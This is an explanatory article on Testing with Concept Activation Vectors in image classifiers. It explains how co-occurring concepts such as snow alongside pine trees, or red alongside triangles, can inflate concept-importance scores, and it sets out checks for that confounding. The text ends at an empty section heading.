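# Controlling for co-occurring concepts when testing concept importance in neural networks: balanced example sets and relative concept activation vectors

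## How a concept's importance is tested, and where co-occurrence enters

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "husky". People who build or audit these networks want to know what determines a score, usually in ordinary terms, such as whether the stripes make the network classify an animal as a zebra. A map of the important pixels shows where in the picture the evidence is, but the viewer still has to guess whether the pattern, colour or shape made the difference. In concept-based explanation, a researcher tests this directly by naming a concept, collecting images that show it, and measuring how the network's output responds to it.

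The best-known way to test a concept's importance is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on a finished network without retraining it, and the concept need not be one that the network learned as a label. But photographs rarely show only one concept at a time. The concept being tested is the target concept, and a co-occurring concept is one that appears with the target more often than without it. The test can then attribute the co-occurring concept's influence to the target.

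### From example images to a direction

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are the layer's activations for that image. If the layer produces $m$ numbers, they represent the image as a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. These spaces are large. For example, a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, arranges a layer's activations in a grid with many channels at each position, and a 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels contains 100,352 numbers.

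To test a concept $C$, the analyst collects a positive set of images that show it and a negative set, usually of random photographs. (If the negatives show another chosen concept instead, the result is a relative CAV.) The positive set is often small. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures per concept to examine the class "dumbbell". In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give an average of about 50 examples per concept for Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. Random photographs are easy to collect, so the negative set can be much larger.

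The analyst then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above zero. Its boundary is a flat surface in the activation space. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the positive examples.

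Analysts fit the boundary with several methods, including logistic regression and support vector machines. A method that needs less computation skips the classifier and subtracts the average activations of the negative set from those of the positive set. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the methods give very similar directions. In all of them, the analyst chooses the CAV's label, such as "striped", and the word's meaning has no effect on the direction, which depends on whatever separates the two sets of images.

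### From a direction to a score

With the direction in hand, the test turns to the class of interest, say zebras. For each zebra image it measures how the zebra output would change if the activations moved a very small distance along the CAV. This is the directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

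Here $x$ is an image, $l$ the chosen layer, $k$ the class and $C$ the concept. The image produces the activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and the rest of the network, $h_{l,k}$, turns them into the raw score for class $k$. The vector $v_C^l$ is the CAV, scaled to length one, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. The fraction is the change in the class score after a small step towards the concept, divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side gives the same number and is quick to compute. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how strongly the class score reacts to each activation, and the dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the results.

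A positive value means that a step towards the concept raises the class score for this image. Kim and colleagues summarise the whole class by counting:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

$X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, the vertical bars give the number of images in a set, and the braces enclose the set of images with a positive derivative. If 63 of 90 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.7.

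Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as a mostly positive, a neutral and a mostly negative influence. They also point out that a derivative barely above zero counts as much as a huge one, so a score of 1 means that the class output rose for every image, whether by a little or a lot. A derivative of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so an irrelevant direction could in principle score 0, just like one with a negative influence.

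### Testing the score against chance

A single score is weak evidence because any two sets of images, even random photographs, yield a CAV and a score. The score also varies with the choice of negative images. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that it may be 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and compute a score on every run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score is further from 0.5 than the variation among runs would explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when an analyst runs more than one test. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, this procedure rejected a high score for "dotted" on the class "zebra".

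Kim and colleagues assume a value for the neutral point, but a common variant measures it. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes computing one group of scores from concept images against random images and a control group from random images against other random images, then comparing the two groups with a t-test. The control group should average 0.5, since a meaningless direction should raise the model's output for the class about as often as it lowers it.

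Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the CAV converges as the number of random images grows, with variance inversely proportional to that number. The score often does not converge, because some class images have a derivative close to zero. The sign of such a derivative flips with the slightest change in the CAV, however many random images were used to train it. Averaging the scores of $s$ separate runs helps because it cuts the variance by a factor of $s$. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images to train one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, so that a derivative near zero counts as about half.

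The t-test is lenient. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried it on concept-class pairs they had picked for being unrelated, such as texture for the class "great white shark", and every result was significant. They then built the baseline from CAVs trained on the example images with shuffled concept labels. With this permutation test, the share of significant results on the shark images fell to 60%. It fell to 13% when they also replaced the derivative with a step of fixed length along the CAV. Some of these "false" positives may be real, since the network might use texture when it scores sharks. But 100% is hard to explain that way, so a significant t-test alone is weak evidence that a concept matters.

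No choice of test statistic fixes a further kind of error. The negatives change from run to run, but all 500 runs use the same positive set, so any peculiarity of that set is present in every run. The procedure can rule out a lucky draw of random photographs, but a score that is wrong in the same way every time will pass.

### A husky classifier that reads only snow

In a hypothetical example, a network scores photographs for the class "husky" based only on how much snow they show. An analyst who does not know this suspects that pine trees matter, and collects 100 photographs of pines as the positive set and 100 random photographs as the negative set. Because pines often grow where it snows, 80 of the pine photographs show snow, compared with only 10 of the random ones.

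Pine tree is the target concept and snow is the co-occurring concept. The imbalance, meaning the frequency of the co-occurring concept in the positive set minus its frequency in the negative set, is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The ground truth, the real influence of the target concept on the model, is zero. A sound test of "pine tree" should therefore find no influence, with scores falling on either side of 0.5 from run to run as sampling noise tilts one CAV slightly towards snow and the next slightly away from it. The analyst should not expect that pattern from these photographs, because every run compares the same 80 snowy positives with a new batch of random negatives that contains only about 10 snowy pictures.

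### Where the two concepts can go together

The counts above describe the example sets, which are only one of the places where snow and pines can occur together. The example sets are the easiest of these to change, because the analyst chose the images and can drop, add, reweight or edit them without changing the network.

Snow and pines may also have often appeared together in the network's training photographs. The network may then represent them along similar directions, so that a CAV for pine trees responds to snow even when the example sets are perfectly balanced. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls it entanglement when a CAV labelled with one concept also responds to another. The paper studies entanglement using three versions of Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape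 and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second, and they pointed in nearly the same direction in the third.

The scores changed too. For the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour, only stripes and triangle scored high across several layers when the training images combined the concepts freely. Once all red shapes were triangles, red scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the entangled CAVs and argue that the network probably does not use red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images. That is plausible but not conclusive, because if only triangles are red, then red is evidence for a triangle, and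 a network could give it some weight without making a mistake. The negative examples were also random images of the kind found in the training set, so the change to the training data may have changed the example sets too. However much each of these contributed, an analyst cannot remove an association the network has already learned without retraining it.

The last place co-occurrence can enter is the set of class images, the husky photographs over which the test counts positive derivatives. If nearly all of them show both snow and pines, the test measures the network's response only where both are present. Whether this matters depends on the part of the network after the chosen layer. If that part is linear, a step along the CAV has the same effect for every image, so the score is 0 or 1 no matter which huskies the analyst picks. Pfau and colleagues use this to explain why their scores grow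 more extreme in layers close to the output. In earlier layers, the response can vary from image to image. For instance, more snow might raise the husky output steeply in a picture with none but have little effect in one that already has plenty. The analyst can swap the class images without retraining, but the score then describes a different group of huskies.

### Three questions that come apart

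Saying that a network "uses" a concept can mean several things. One is that the concept can be read from a layer, and the usual evidence is the accuracy of the CAV's linear classifier on images it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues found that colours can be read with high accuracy throughout the network, while objects and people become easier to read in the higher layers. High accuracy is weaker evidence in the husky case, because a classifier that ignored pines and called every snowy picture a pine would get 80 of the positives and 90 of the negatives right. Its accuracy would be 85%, within the 80 to 95% range that Nicolson and colleagues give as typical for CAV classifiers.

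The directional derivative and the TCAV score measure whether the output responds to a concept's direction. This is separate from whether a layer encodes the concept, because a layer can hold information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Even when a classifier detects a concept accurately, the concept's TCAV scores can be inconsistent across layers. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, classifiers for shape concepts were more than 93% accurate in every layer, but the score for "cross" on the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

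Neither result shows whether changing the concept in the image would change the output. The causal concept effect measures this, as the average change in the output when one concept is added or removed and all else is held fixed. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the example of a model whose output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. If 90% of the cats in the data are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the CAV for "cat" may lie close to the one for colour. TCAV may then rate "cat" as important to the output, even though turning a white cat into a white dog would not change the output.

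The test for pine works the same way. A classifier can separate the pine photographs from the random ones, and the husky score may well rise along the resulting direction, because that direction can point partly towards snow. But adding pine trees to a husky photograph without changing the snow does not change the score.

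## How a co-occurring concept gets into the score

The husky score rises along the pine direction because that direction points partly towards snow. A small model of the activations lets us calculate how much it points towards snow and see why the TCAV score reaches its maximum.

Suppose that the chosen layer represents pine trees along a direction $u_A$ and snow along a direction $u_B$. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular, so the network itself keeps the two concepts completely apart. The activations for an image are then

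$$a = p\,u_A + s\,u_B + \text{noise}$$

where $p$ is 1 if the image shows a pine tree and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ does the same for snow. The noise stands for everything else in the picture and has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. None of the random photographs shows a pine.

### The snow in the pine direction

The simplest CAV is the average of the positive activations minus the average of the negative ones. With enough images the noise averages out, which leaves

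$$v_{\text{mean}} = (1 - 0)\,u_A + (0.80 - 0.10)\,u_B = u_A + 0.7\,u_B$$

The snow component equals the imbalance, so the vector lies 35 degrees away from the pine direction. This component depends on the negatives as much as the positives. If the analyst replaced the random photographs with pictures of tropical beaches, the snow component would rise to 0.8 even though the pine photographs stayed the same.

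A linear discriminant is a classifier that also takes account of how much the activations vary within each set. In this model it divides each component of the mean difference by the variance within the sets. The pine coordinate varies only through noise, so its variance is 0.1. The snow coordinate varies more, because 20 pine photographs have no snow and 10 random ones do. A yes-or-no quantity with frequency $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, which is 0.16 for the positives and 0.09 for the negatives. The average is 0.125, and the noise brings it to 0.225:

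$$v_{\text{disc}} \propto \frac{1}{0.1}\,u_A + \frac{0.7}{0.225}\,u_B \propto u_A + 0.31\,u_B$$

This CAV lies only 17 degrees from the pine direction, so the discriminant has removed more than half of the snow.

This improvement does not change the score. Because the husky output depends only on snow, its gradient points along $u_B$. With both CAVs scaled to length one, the directional derivative is 0.57 times the full effect of snow for the mean difference and 0.30 times for the discriminant. Both derivatives are positive for every husky photograph, so both CAVs give "pine tree" a TCAV score of 1.0, the same as a perfect CAV for snow. The score counts only the sign of the derivative, so when the target concept has no influence of its own, any amount of snow in the CAV is enough to determine that sign.

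The size of the leak does matter when the target concept and the co-occurring concept affect the output in opposite directions. Suppose that pines lower the husky output by half as much as snow raises it. Along the mean difference, the two effects add up to −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, which gives a score of 1.0 when it should be 0. Along the discriminant, they add up to −0.5 + 0.31 = −0.19, which gives the correct score of 0. If pines lowered the output by only a fifth as much as snow raises it, both CAVs would get the sign wrong. This error can't occur in a network that does not respond to snow, because the snow component of the CAV then adds nothing to the derivative.

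### From no imbalance to complete overlap

The table shows how the two CAVs change with the snow in the example sets. The pine component is 1 throughout, and the last column gives the score of the network that depends only on snow.

| Pine photographs with snow | Random photographs with snow | Snow component, mean difference | Snow component, discriminant | TCAV score for "pine tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
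| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, by chance |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A smaller imbalance gives the CAV a smaller snow component, but the score stays at 1.0 unless noise flips that component's sign. With 100 images in each set, the noise in the snow component of the mean difference has a standard deviation of about 0.045. An imbalance of 0.10 is more than twice that, so about 99% of such example sets would still produce a score of 1.0. At an imbalance of 0.05, 87% would. Collecting more images makes this worse. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the CAV varies less when the random set is larger, but if the sets are unbalanced, it settles around the tilted direction. With 1,000 images in each set, an imbalance of just 0.03 gives a score of 1.0 about 98%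 of the time.

When the imbalance is zero, noise alone determines the sign. A single run then scores 0 or 1, and the analyst has to average many runs to get a score near 0.5. Even the average can mislead, because every run uses the same positive images and so shares their noise. If that noise lies one standard deviation towards snow, about 84% of the runs will score 1, and a t-test on 500 runs will show a significant influence of pine trees.

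At the other extreme, every pine photograph shows snow and no random photograph does. Snow no longer varies within either set, so the discriminant does not discount it, and both methods return $u_A + u_B$. An analyst testing "snow" could have collected the same images, so no way of fitting a CAV can separate the two concepts from these examples.

### When training a classifier helps

Between the extremes, the discriminant's advantage depends on two variances. If $\delta$ is the imbalance, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $v$ the average variance of snow within the sets, its snow component is

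$$\delta \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v}$$

When the layer represents pines clearly, the noise is small and the classifier can rely on the pine coordinate. Reducing the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the leak from 0.31 to 0.05. Snow becomes useful evidence when the layer represents pines poorly. At a noise variance of 1, the leak is 0.62, not much less than the 0.7 for the mean difference. So a trained classifier protects least against the leak when the network barely encodes the concept. The variance $v$ comes from pines without snow and snow without pines, and the leak grows as these exceptions become rarer.

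Regularisation can remove most of the advantage. A layer usually has far more activations than the analyst has examples, so analysts often penalise large weights. In ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the penalty has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ to both variances. The snow component in the husky model becomes $0.7\,(0.1+\lambda)/(0.225+\lambda)$, which is 0.63 for $\lambda = 1$. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show more generally in *Concept Activation Vectors* that, with a strong enough penalty and sets of equal size, the ridge direction approaches the difference of the means. They also show that two quicker methods, pattern-based CAVs and FastCAV, give vectors in exactly the same direction as that difference. Switching between these methods therefore doesn't change how much the co-occurring concept affects the score.

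One might still hope that a classifier would ignore snow if pines alone were enough to separate the examples perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may not. They study probing classifiers, which are trained to read a concept from a network's activations, as the classifier behind a CAV is. Their lemma makes these assumptions:

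- The activations are fixed and split cleanly into features that the target concept causes and other features.
- The target's own features separate the positive examples from the negative ones without error.
- The activations are centred on zero, so that the boundary passes through the origin.
- The classifier maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of a classifier that uses only the target's features, the other features also separate positives from negatives.

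Under these conditions the trained classifier always gives some weight to the other features, even though they don't improve its accuracy. Support vector machines are built to maximise the margin, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on separable examples.

The proof relies on rotating the classifier slightly. In the husky case, we measure both coordinates from the midpoint between the sets, and suppose that the pine photograph closest to the boundary shows snow and the closest random photograph does not. Each is 0.5 from the boundary of a pine-only classifier, and each has a snow coordinate of 0.5 on its own side. Tilting the classifier 10 degrees towards snow reduces the pine coordinate's contribution from 0.5 to 0.492 but adds 0.087 from the snow coordinate, so the distance grows to 0.579. For small angles, the loss grows with the square of the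 angle and the gain with the angle, so a slight tilt always increases the distance.

The photographs that break the pattern could prevent this, but only if they are close to the boundary. A pine without snow that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.602 and does not limit the margin. If it had started at 0.5, the tilt would have brought it to 0.405, and using pines alone would have given a wider margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that the last condition in the list is necessary as well as sufficient when the target concept has a single feature. With 80 snowy pine photographs and 90 random ones without snow, the probability that the closest photograph on each side fits the pattern is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, provided that closeness to the boundary is unrelated to snow. Both example sets contain exceptions, but whether these prevent the tilt depends on the few images closest to the boundary, which the analyst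 has probably never singled out.

The lemma gives no minimum size for the tilt. That would make the lemma less important for a method that measured size, but TCAV keeps only the sign. Although Kumar and colleagues list the assumption of fixed activations as a limitation of their theory, it does not restrict TCAV, because the test never retrains the network. The assumption of a clean split into separate features is less realistic, but it favours the classifier.

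Their experiments with text dropped these assumptions. In one, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They first trained a task classifier that did not use negation. They then fitted probing classifiers for negation and repeatedly removed the directions they found from the activations. Although the task classifier did not use negation, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. Repeated removal always destroys some information, but this difference between correlated and uncorrelated data points to leakage, meaning that the "negation" directions contained part of what the classifier needed to recognise contradictions. Taking the loss of accuracy as proof that the classifier relied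 on negation would be the same mistake as crediting pine trees with the effect of snow.

### Red and triangles in Elements

The red-triangle experiment by Nicolson and colleagues is the clearest published case of a suspicious score on data the experimenters controlled. Each image contains four objects. In the version they used here, each object has one of three colours, four shapes and three textures. They trained a small six-layer convolutional network to detect which combinations of two or three concepts were present, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares".

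They linked red to triangles by removing combinations from an unaltered first version. The second version had no red shapes other than triangles, so classes such as "red circles" were removed. In the third, every triangle was red, which ruled out classes such as "blue triangles". They trained a network on each version and computed about 30 CAVs per concept, each with different random negatives. They compared the CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

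In the second version, red already scored high for the class "striped triangles", although its CAV was still only slightly similar to triangle's CAV. We would expect this from the husky model, since a slight tilt is enough to determine the sign.

The tilt might have come from the network, the example sets or both, and the paper's appendix suggests that the example sets contained the association. Each positive image for a concept contains four objects that all show it, with their other properties drawn from the combinations that occur in the dataset. In the second version, the only red objects are triangles, so every object in the "red" images should have been a triangle. The negatives were random images from the same dataset, in which roughly a third to a half of the objects would be triangles, depending on how the generator samples. In the unaltered version, triangles made up about a quarter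 of the objects in both the positives and the negatives. The difference in the share of triangles between the two sets therefore rose from about zero to between 0.5 and 0.67 at the same time as the network's training data changed.

That imbalance alone could produce a high score for red. The class depends on triangles, and a "red" CAV from these examples would contain a triangle component even if the network represented red and triangle along perpendicular directions. In the third version, which is even less informative, the positive images for both "red" and "triangle" show four red triangles, so the two CAVs would be nearly identical in any network.

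Another test in the appendix has the same problem. The paper formally defines the CAV for one concept as entangled with another concept if every image that shows the other concept lies further along the CAV than every image that does not. Nicolson and colleagues compared where red, triangle and random images fall along each CAV. In the unaltered dataset, triangle images fell about as far along the red CAV as random images did. In the altered datasets, they fell further towards red. But the triangle images also came from the altered datasets, where triangles are red more often than objects in general. The shift may therefore be due entirely to the colour of the test images.

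The example sets can also explain why CAVs for colours that exclude each other, such as red and green, pointed in partly opposite directions. The "red" images contain no green objects and the random images do, so the imbalance of green is negative. If a network represented $k$ equally common colours along perpendicular directions of equal length, CAVs computed as the difference of the means would have a cosine similarity of $-1/(k-1)$ for any two colours, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues report weaker opposition in a version of the dataset with more colours and shapes, and find that its strength roughly follows the number of concepts in each group. They suggest that the network has learned to treat one colour as evidence against another. It may have, but the example sets would create the same pattern even if it had not.

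### Whether correct answers show that the model ignores red

The network's perfect record on striped triangles, from which Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably ignores red, is weak evidence. It is easy to construct a network that has the same record and uses red anyway. Suppose that it scores an object for "striped triangle" by

$$4 \times \text{triangle} + 4 \times \text{striped} + 1 \times \text{red} - 6$$

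and accepts the object if the result is positive. A striped blue triangle gets 2 and a striped red one gets 3, so it accepts both. A spotted red triangle gets −1 and a striped blue square gets −2, so it rejects both. It makes no mistakes on any object in the second dataset, yet red raises its output every time, and a high TCAV score for red would be correct. Accuracy on new combinations would not expose it either, since a striped red square would get −1 and the network would rightly reject it. To find the sensitivity, one would have to recolour an object and compare the raw outputs.

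The 2,374 test images with striped triangles are also less revealing than the other 2,626. A network that gave red too much weight would tend to accept red triangles without stripes, which are among the 2,626. Such errors were probably rare, because Nicolson and colleagues trained their networks to very high accuracy, but the formula shows that a network can give red moderate weight without making any.

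The design of the dataset provides a better argument for Nicolson and colleagues' conclusion. The dataset has a class for every combination of concepts, so a network has to distinguish the concepts to be accurate on all the classes. This argument works well for the unaltered version, where colour provides no information about shape. In the second version, it is weakest for red and triangle, the pair that matters most, because Nicolson and colleagues removed the classes that would force a network to distinguish them, such as "red circles".

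The high score for red could therefore come from triangles in the "red" examples, overlapping directions in the network, or a real response to red. The published comparison changes the network and the example sets together. Testing each network with the other's example sets would separate the first two causes. If the network trained on the unaltered data gave red a high score with example sets from the second version, the examples alone could explain the result. The reverse combination would test the network's contribution, but it would require images of red squares and circles, which that network never saw in training.

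### Directions that the network shares

The pine and snow directions in the husky model can also overlap. Suppose that $u_A \cdot u_B = 0.6$ after training, and that the analyst has balanced the sets so that half the images in each show snow. The difference of the means is now exactly $u_A$, so the examples add no snow component to the pine CAV. Adding snow to a picture still moves its activations 0.6 along that CAV, because the network itself entangles the two concepts. No choice of examples will remove this entanglement from the pine direction.

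Its effect on the score depends on the layers that follow. If the husky output increases along $u_B$, then adding a pine raises that output 0.6 times as much as adding snow does. The TCAV score is 1.0, which is correct here because the network responds to pines partly as it responds to snow. The analyst would be wrong only to conclude that the network uses pines as separate evidence for a husky.

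The later layers may instead cancel the overlap. If the output increases along $u_B - 0.6\,u_A$, which is perpendicular to $u_A$, then adding a pine has no effect on it. The difference of the means gives the correct derivative of zero, apart from noise. The linear discriminant, however, subtracts some of the variation due to snow to detect pines more reliably, so its direction becomes $u_A - 0.43\,u_B$. The derivative along that direction is negative for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 and pines appear to count against huskies. The trained classifier leaked less than the mean difference when the examples were unbalanced, but here it gives the wrong answer even though the examples are balanced.

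Two CAVs can be similar because of the examples or because of the network, and the similarity alone doesn't show which. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for bicycle, road and hedge. Hedge is the least obvious match, and they noticed that many of their hedge photographs also showed a path or road beside the hedge. An analyst could replace those photographs with ones of hedges in open fields and compute the similarity again. If the similarity disappeared, it came from the photographs. If it persisted even though roads and paths were now equally common in both sets, it more likely came from the network.

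## Finding out whether a test is confounded

A test is confounded when it attributes a co-occurring concept's influence to the target concept. An analyst who gets a score of 1.0 for "pine tree" does not know that the network responds only to snow, but she can look for signs of another concept in the photographs, the CAV and the score. It makes sense to start with the photographs, because she can check them without the network.

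### Count the other concepts in both sets

The analyst lists every concept that might affect the husky output and counts how many photographs in each set show it. Suppose she finds this:

| Concept | Pine photographs | Random photographs | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 80% | 10% | +0.70 |
| Sky | 90% | 70% | +0.20 |
| Mountain | 25% | 5% | +0.20 |
| Person | 5% | 30% | −0.25 |

Sky appears in more of the pine photographs than snow does, but it is also common in the random photographs, so it is much less imbalanced than snow. People appear less often in the pine photographs than in the random ones, so the pine CAV points partly away from people. If people in a picture lowered the husky output, this would raise the pine score. The random photographs change from run to run, so the analyst can count how often each concept appears in a sample from the pool that supplies them. She should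 also count the photographs that show pines without snow or snow without pines, because a trained classifier needs these exceptions to tell the two apart.

Counting can't show whether the network responds to any of these concepts, and it covers only the concepts on the list. Properties of the whole picture, such as framing or lighting, are the easiest to leave off. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a CAV for "striped" on texture images, many of them with stripes filling the frame. The classifier put only 44 of 150 zebra photographs on the striped side. When Martin added one zebra photograph with stripes only in the centre to the positive set, that number rose to 136, and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. Martin's explanation is that the classifier had learned to detect stripes that fill the image, which a count of objects would not have revealed.

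### Sort images along the CAV

Sorting can reveal a theme that the analyst never thought to list. Kim and colleagues took images they had not used to train a CAV and ranked them by cosine similarity to it. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV all showed women wearing ties. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to look for biases in the example images.

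The husky analyst should sort photographs without pines, because pines tend to rank highest and may hide whatever else the CAV contains. Suppose she ranks 1,000 such photographs, 100 of which show snow, by how far they lie along the CAV. In the model from the previous section, about 56 of the top 100 would show snow if she had computed the CAV as a difference of means, and about 31 if she had used the discriminant. With a CAV that had no snow component, about 10 would. Sorting can therefore reveal a large snow component but can easily miss a small one. At an imbalance of 0.10, which was still enough for a score of 1.0, only about 16 of the top 100 would show snow, too small a difference from 10 to notice by glancing at the first few pictures.

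Martin warns that sorting is prone to confirmation bias, since people who expect to see a concept in the top images will usually find it. The analyst can reduce this risk by asking someone who doesn't know the CAV's label to describe the top and bottom images, or by counting how many images in each group contain snow.

Even a convincing ranking shows only what the direction represents, not how it affects the network's predictions. Martin found that a CAV for "banded" textures sorted zebra photographs well, although its TCAV score for the class "zebra" was 0 in the same layer.

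### Compare the CAV with other CAVs

If the analyst also trains a CAV for snow, she can compute its cosine similarity to the pine CAV. A high value is a reason to look further, but it is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on the negative images. Suppose that two CAVs are differences of means that share a negative set:

$$v_1 = \mu_1 - \mu_N, \qquad v_2 = \mu_2 - \mu_N$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations of the two positive sets, and $\mu_N$ is the average of the negatives. The CAVs are two sides of a triangle that meet at $\mu_N$. If the three averages are equally far apart, the CAVs are 60 degrees apart and their cosine similarity is 0.5, even if the two concepts are unrelated. Two sets of random photographs, with a third random set as their shared negatives, would also give about 0.5 if all three sets were the same size. The analyst can avoid this by using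 a separate batch of random negatives for each concept.

A low similarity does not rule out a leak. With an imbalance of 0.10, the pine CAV has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the snow direction, but the score is still 1.0. Noise also makes CAVs look less similar than they would with more data. It therefore helps to compare the similarity with that between two CAVs for the same concept, trained with different negative examples. If two pine CAVs have a similarity of 0.3, then a similarity of 0.2 between pine and snow is high.

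### A skin-lesion classifier

Nicolson and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they tested a network that detects melanoma. They modelled the experiment on an earlier skin-cancer study whose data are not public. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. It reached an area under the curve of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random melanoma above a random other lesion 91% of the time. The concepts came from derm7pt, another collection, in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts. The labels record, for example, whether a lesion has regular, irregular or no visible blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues also labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers themselves as possible confounders. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs.

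With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, which is close to guessing if the sets are equal in size. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images labeled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. The importance scores looked reassuring because irregular structures scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores were consistent across layers.

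However, with the "absent" negatives, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings often had the highest cosine similarity to each other. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 to the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity to all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that this happened because the opposite concepts shared a negative set. They concluded that the CAVs did not represent the concepts they were labeled with, and declined to interpret the scores. They also did not trust the CAVs from random negatives, because those were so inaccurate.

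A small calculation shows how the shared negatives could produce this result. Let $p$ be the change in the average activations when vascular structures are present, and let $r$ be a perpendicular change that separates regular structures from irregular ones. Compared with lesions that have no such structures, the two CAVs are $p + r$ and $p - r$, and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{|p|^2 - |r|^2}{|p|^2 + |r|^2}$$

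This equals 0.11 if $p$ is about 12% longer than $r$. Now suppose the negatives are random lesions, a fifth of which have vascular structures, half regular and half irregular. The shared part shrinks to $0.8p$ and the similarity becomes −0.11. The similarity has changed sign even though the positive images and the network are the same.

The pattern disappeared when Nicolson and colleagues used random negatives, and they take this as support for their explanation. But a classifier that does little better than guessing produces a CAV that is mostly noise, and noise would also hide the pattern. Kim and colleagues point out that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, naturally have CAVs that are far from perpendicular, so the similarity of 0.11 is not alarming by itself. An "irregular" CAV that partly represents the presence of vascular structures may still contain information about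 irregularity. The decision not to interpret the scores was still sound, because nobody could tell which part of the CAV had produced them.

The confounders were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80 to 90%, but the CAV for dark borders gave most weight to the top of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example images horizontally and vertically, the classifiers for the confounders became more accurate and their scores were significant in more layers. This suggests that the examples had a position bias, which a list of objects would not have revealed, although flipping reduced the weight at the top only slightly. The scores remained inconclusive. There was weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners, and rulers had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in a later layer.

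### Apply the CAV to images of the other concept

The analyst can avoid the problem of shared negatives by measuring how far snowy photographs lie along the pine CAV, which doesn't require a second CAV. Nicolson and colleagues' formal definition of entanglement uses the same measurement, but it is too strict for ordinary photographs because it requires every snowy photograph to lie further along the CAV than every photograph without snow. A more practical measure is the share of pairs, each with one snowy and one snowless photograph, in which the snowy one lies further along. This should be about 50% if the CAV doesn't respond to snow. In the husky model it is 90% for the difference of means and 75% for the discriminant, although neither CAV would meet the strict definition in a test with 100 photographs of each kind. At an imbalance of 0.10, the share for the difference of means is 59%.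 With 100 photographs of each kind, chance typically moves the share by about 4 percentage points, so the analyst would need several hundred to be confident in that result.

None of the test photographs should show pines, and the snowy ones should otherwise resemble the rest. If the snowy ones differ in some other way, the CAV may be responding to that difference, as with the redder triangles in Elements.

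A share well above 50% shows that the pine CAV responds to snow, but the cause could be the example sets or the network's own representation. The share also doesn't show that snow affects the husky output.

### Change the negative set

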